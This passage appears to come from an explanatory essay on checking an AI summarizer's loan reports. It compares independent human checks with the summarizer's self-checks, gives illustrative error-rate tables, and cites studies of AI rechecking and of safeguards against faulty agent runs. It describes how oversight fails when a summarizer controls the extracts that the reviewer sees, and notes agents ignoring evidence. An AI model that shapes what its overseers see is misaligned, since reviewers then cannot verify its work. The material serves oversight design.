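A partial check, like a second summarizer, adds protection only if it catches errors that the first summarizer missed. Let *t* be the share of those errors that it catches. With *p* again for the share of faulty reports and *s* for the summarizer's catch rate, the share of reports that still get through with an undetected error is:

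p(1 − s)(1 − t)

The next table compares four ways to spend the officer's half hour. It assumes that passages chosen based on past errors cover 40 percent of the errors the summarizer missed, and that the summarizer's own list covers 10 percent. It also assumes that 60 percent of the missed errors are among the 15 figures behind the recommendation, each of which takes two minutes to trace, and that the officer notices 80 percent of the errors in the material they check.

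| Use of the half hour | Missed errors caught | Faulty reports accepted per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra check | 0% | 3.0 |
| 50 random passages | 4% | 2.9 |
| 50 passages from the summarizer's list | 8% | 2.8 |
| 50 passages chosen from past errors | 32% | 2.0 |
| 15 figures behind the recommendation | 48% | 1.6 |

If the last row were accurate, the summary and the tracing together would take about 116 hours per 100 reports. That would be much faster than a full read and slightly safer, since a full read lets two faulty reports through. These percentages are illustrative, and errors that the summarizer missed may also be harder for the officer to notice. The bank can measure the real values as it would for a second summarizer, using planted errors that the first one missed.

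Adding more checks doesn't help much if they all rely on the summarizer's reading of the same passage. The bank could ask the summarizer to list suspect passages, rate its confidence in each, and recheck its own work. If the summarizer has misread the loan contract, all three checks will probably miss the error. When Ahuja had AI models recheck their own output against the source, the process took 2.3 times as long as it did without the recheck. The share of items that people had to review fell from 49 to 44 percent, but accuracy didn't improve, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 set-ups instead of 17.

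Random reading is independent of the summarizer if the officer picks the passages and opens the sources directly. Reading guided by the officer's own knowledge or the bank's past errors is also independent. Tracing the recommendation is independent if the officer follows the report's citations to the original documents, but not if the summarizer decides which figures matter or supplies the extracts. Recomputing a ratio doesn't rely on the summarizer, but it uses the audit system's figures, so it missed the error. The comparison with interest payments was stronger because the bank statements came from neither AI system.

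Wang and colleagues also asked which safeguards could have caught the faults in their 95 failed runs. A separate judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored would have caught 74 percent of them, and checking the agents' beliefs against the outside world would have caught 43 percent. These figures are an AI model's judgements from the logs, and nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place. Both safeguards need access to the original evidence, and so does the loan officer. If the bank receives only the extracts of the loan contract that the summarizer chose, the officer can't independently check the figure in passage 640.
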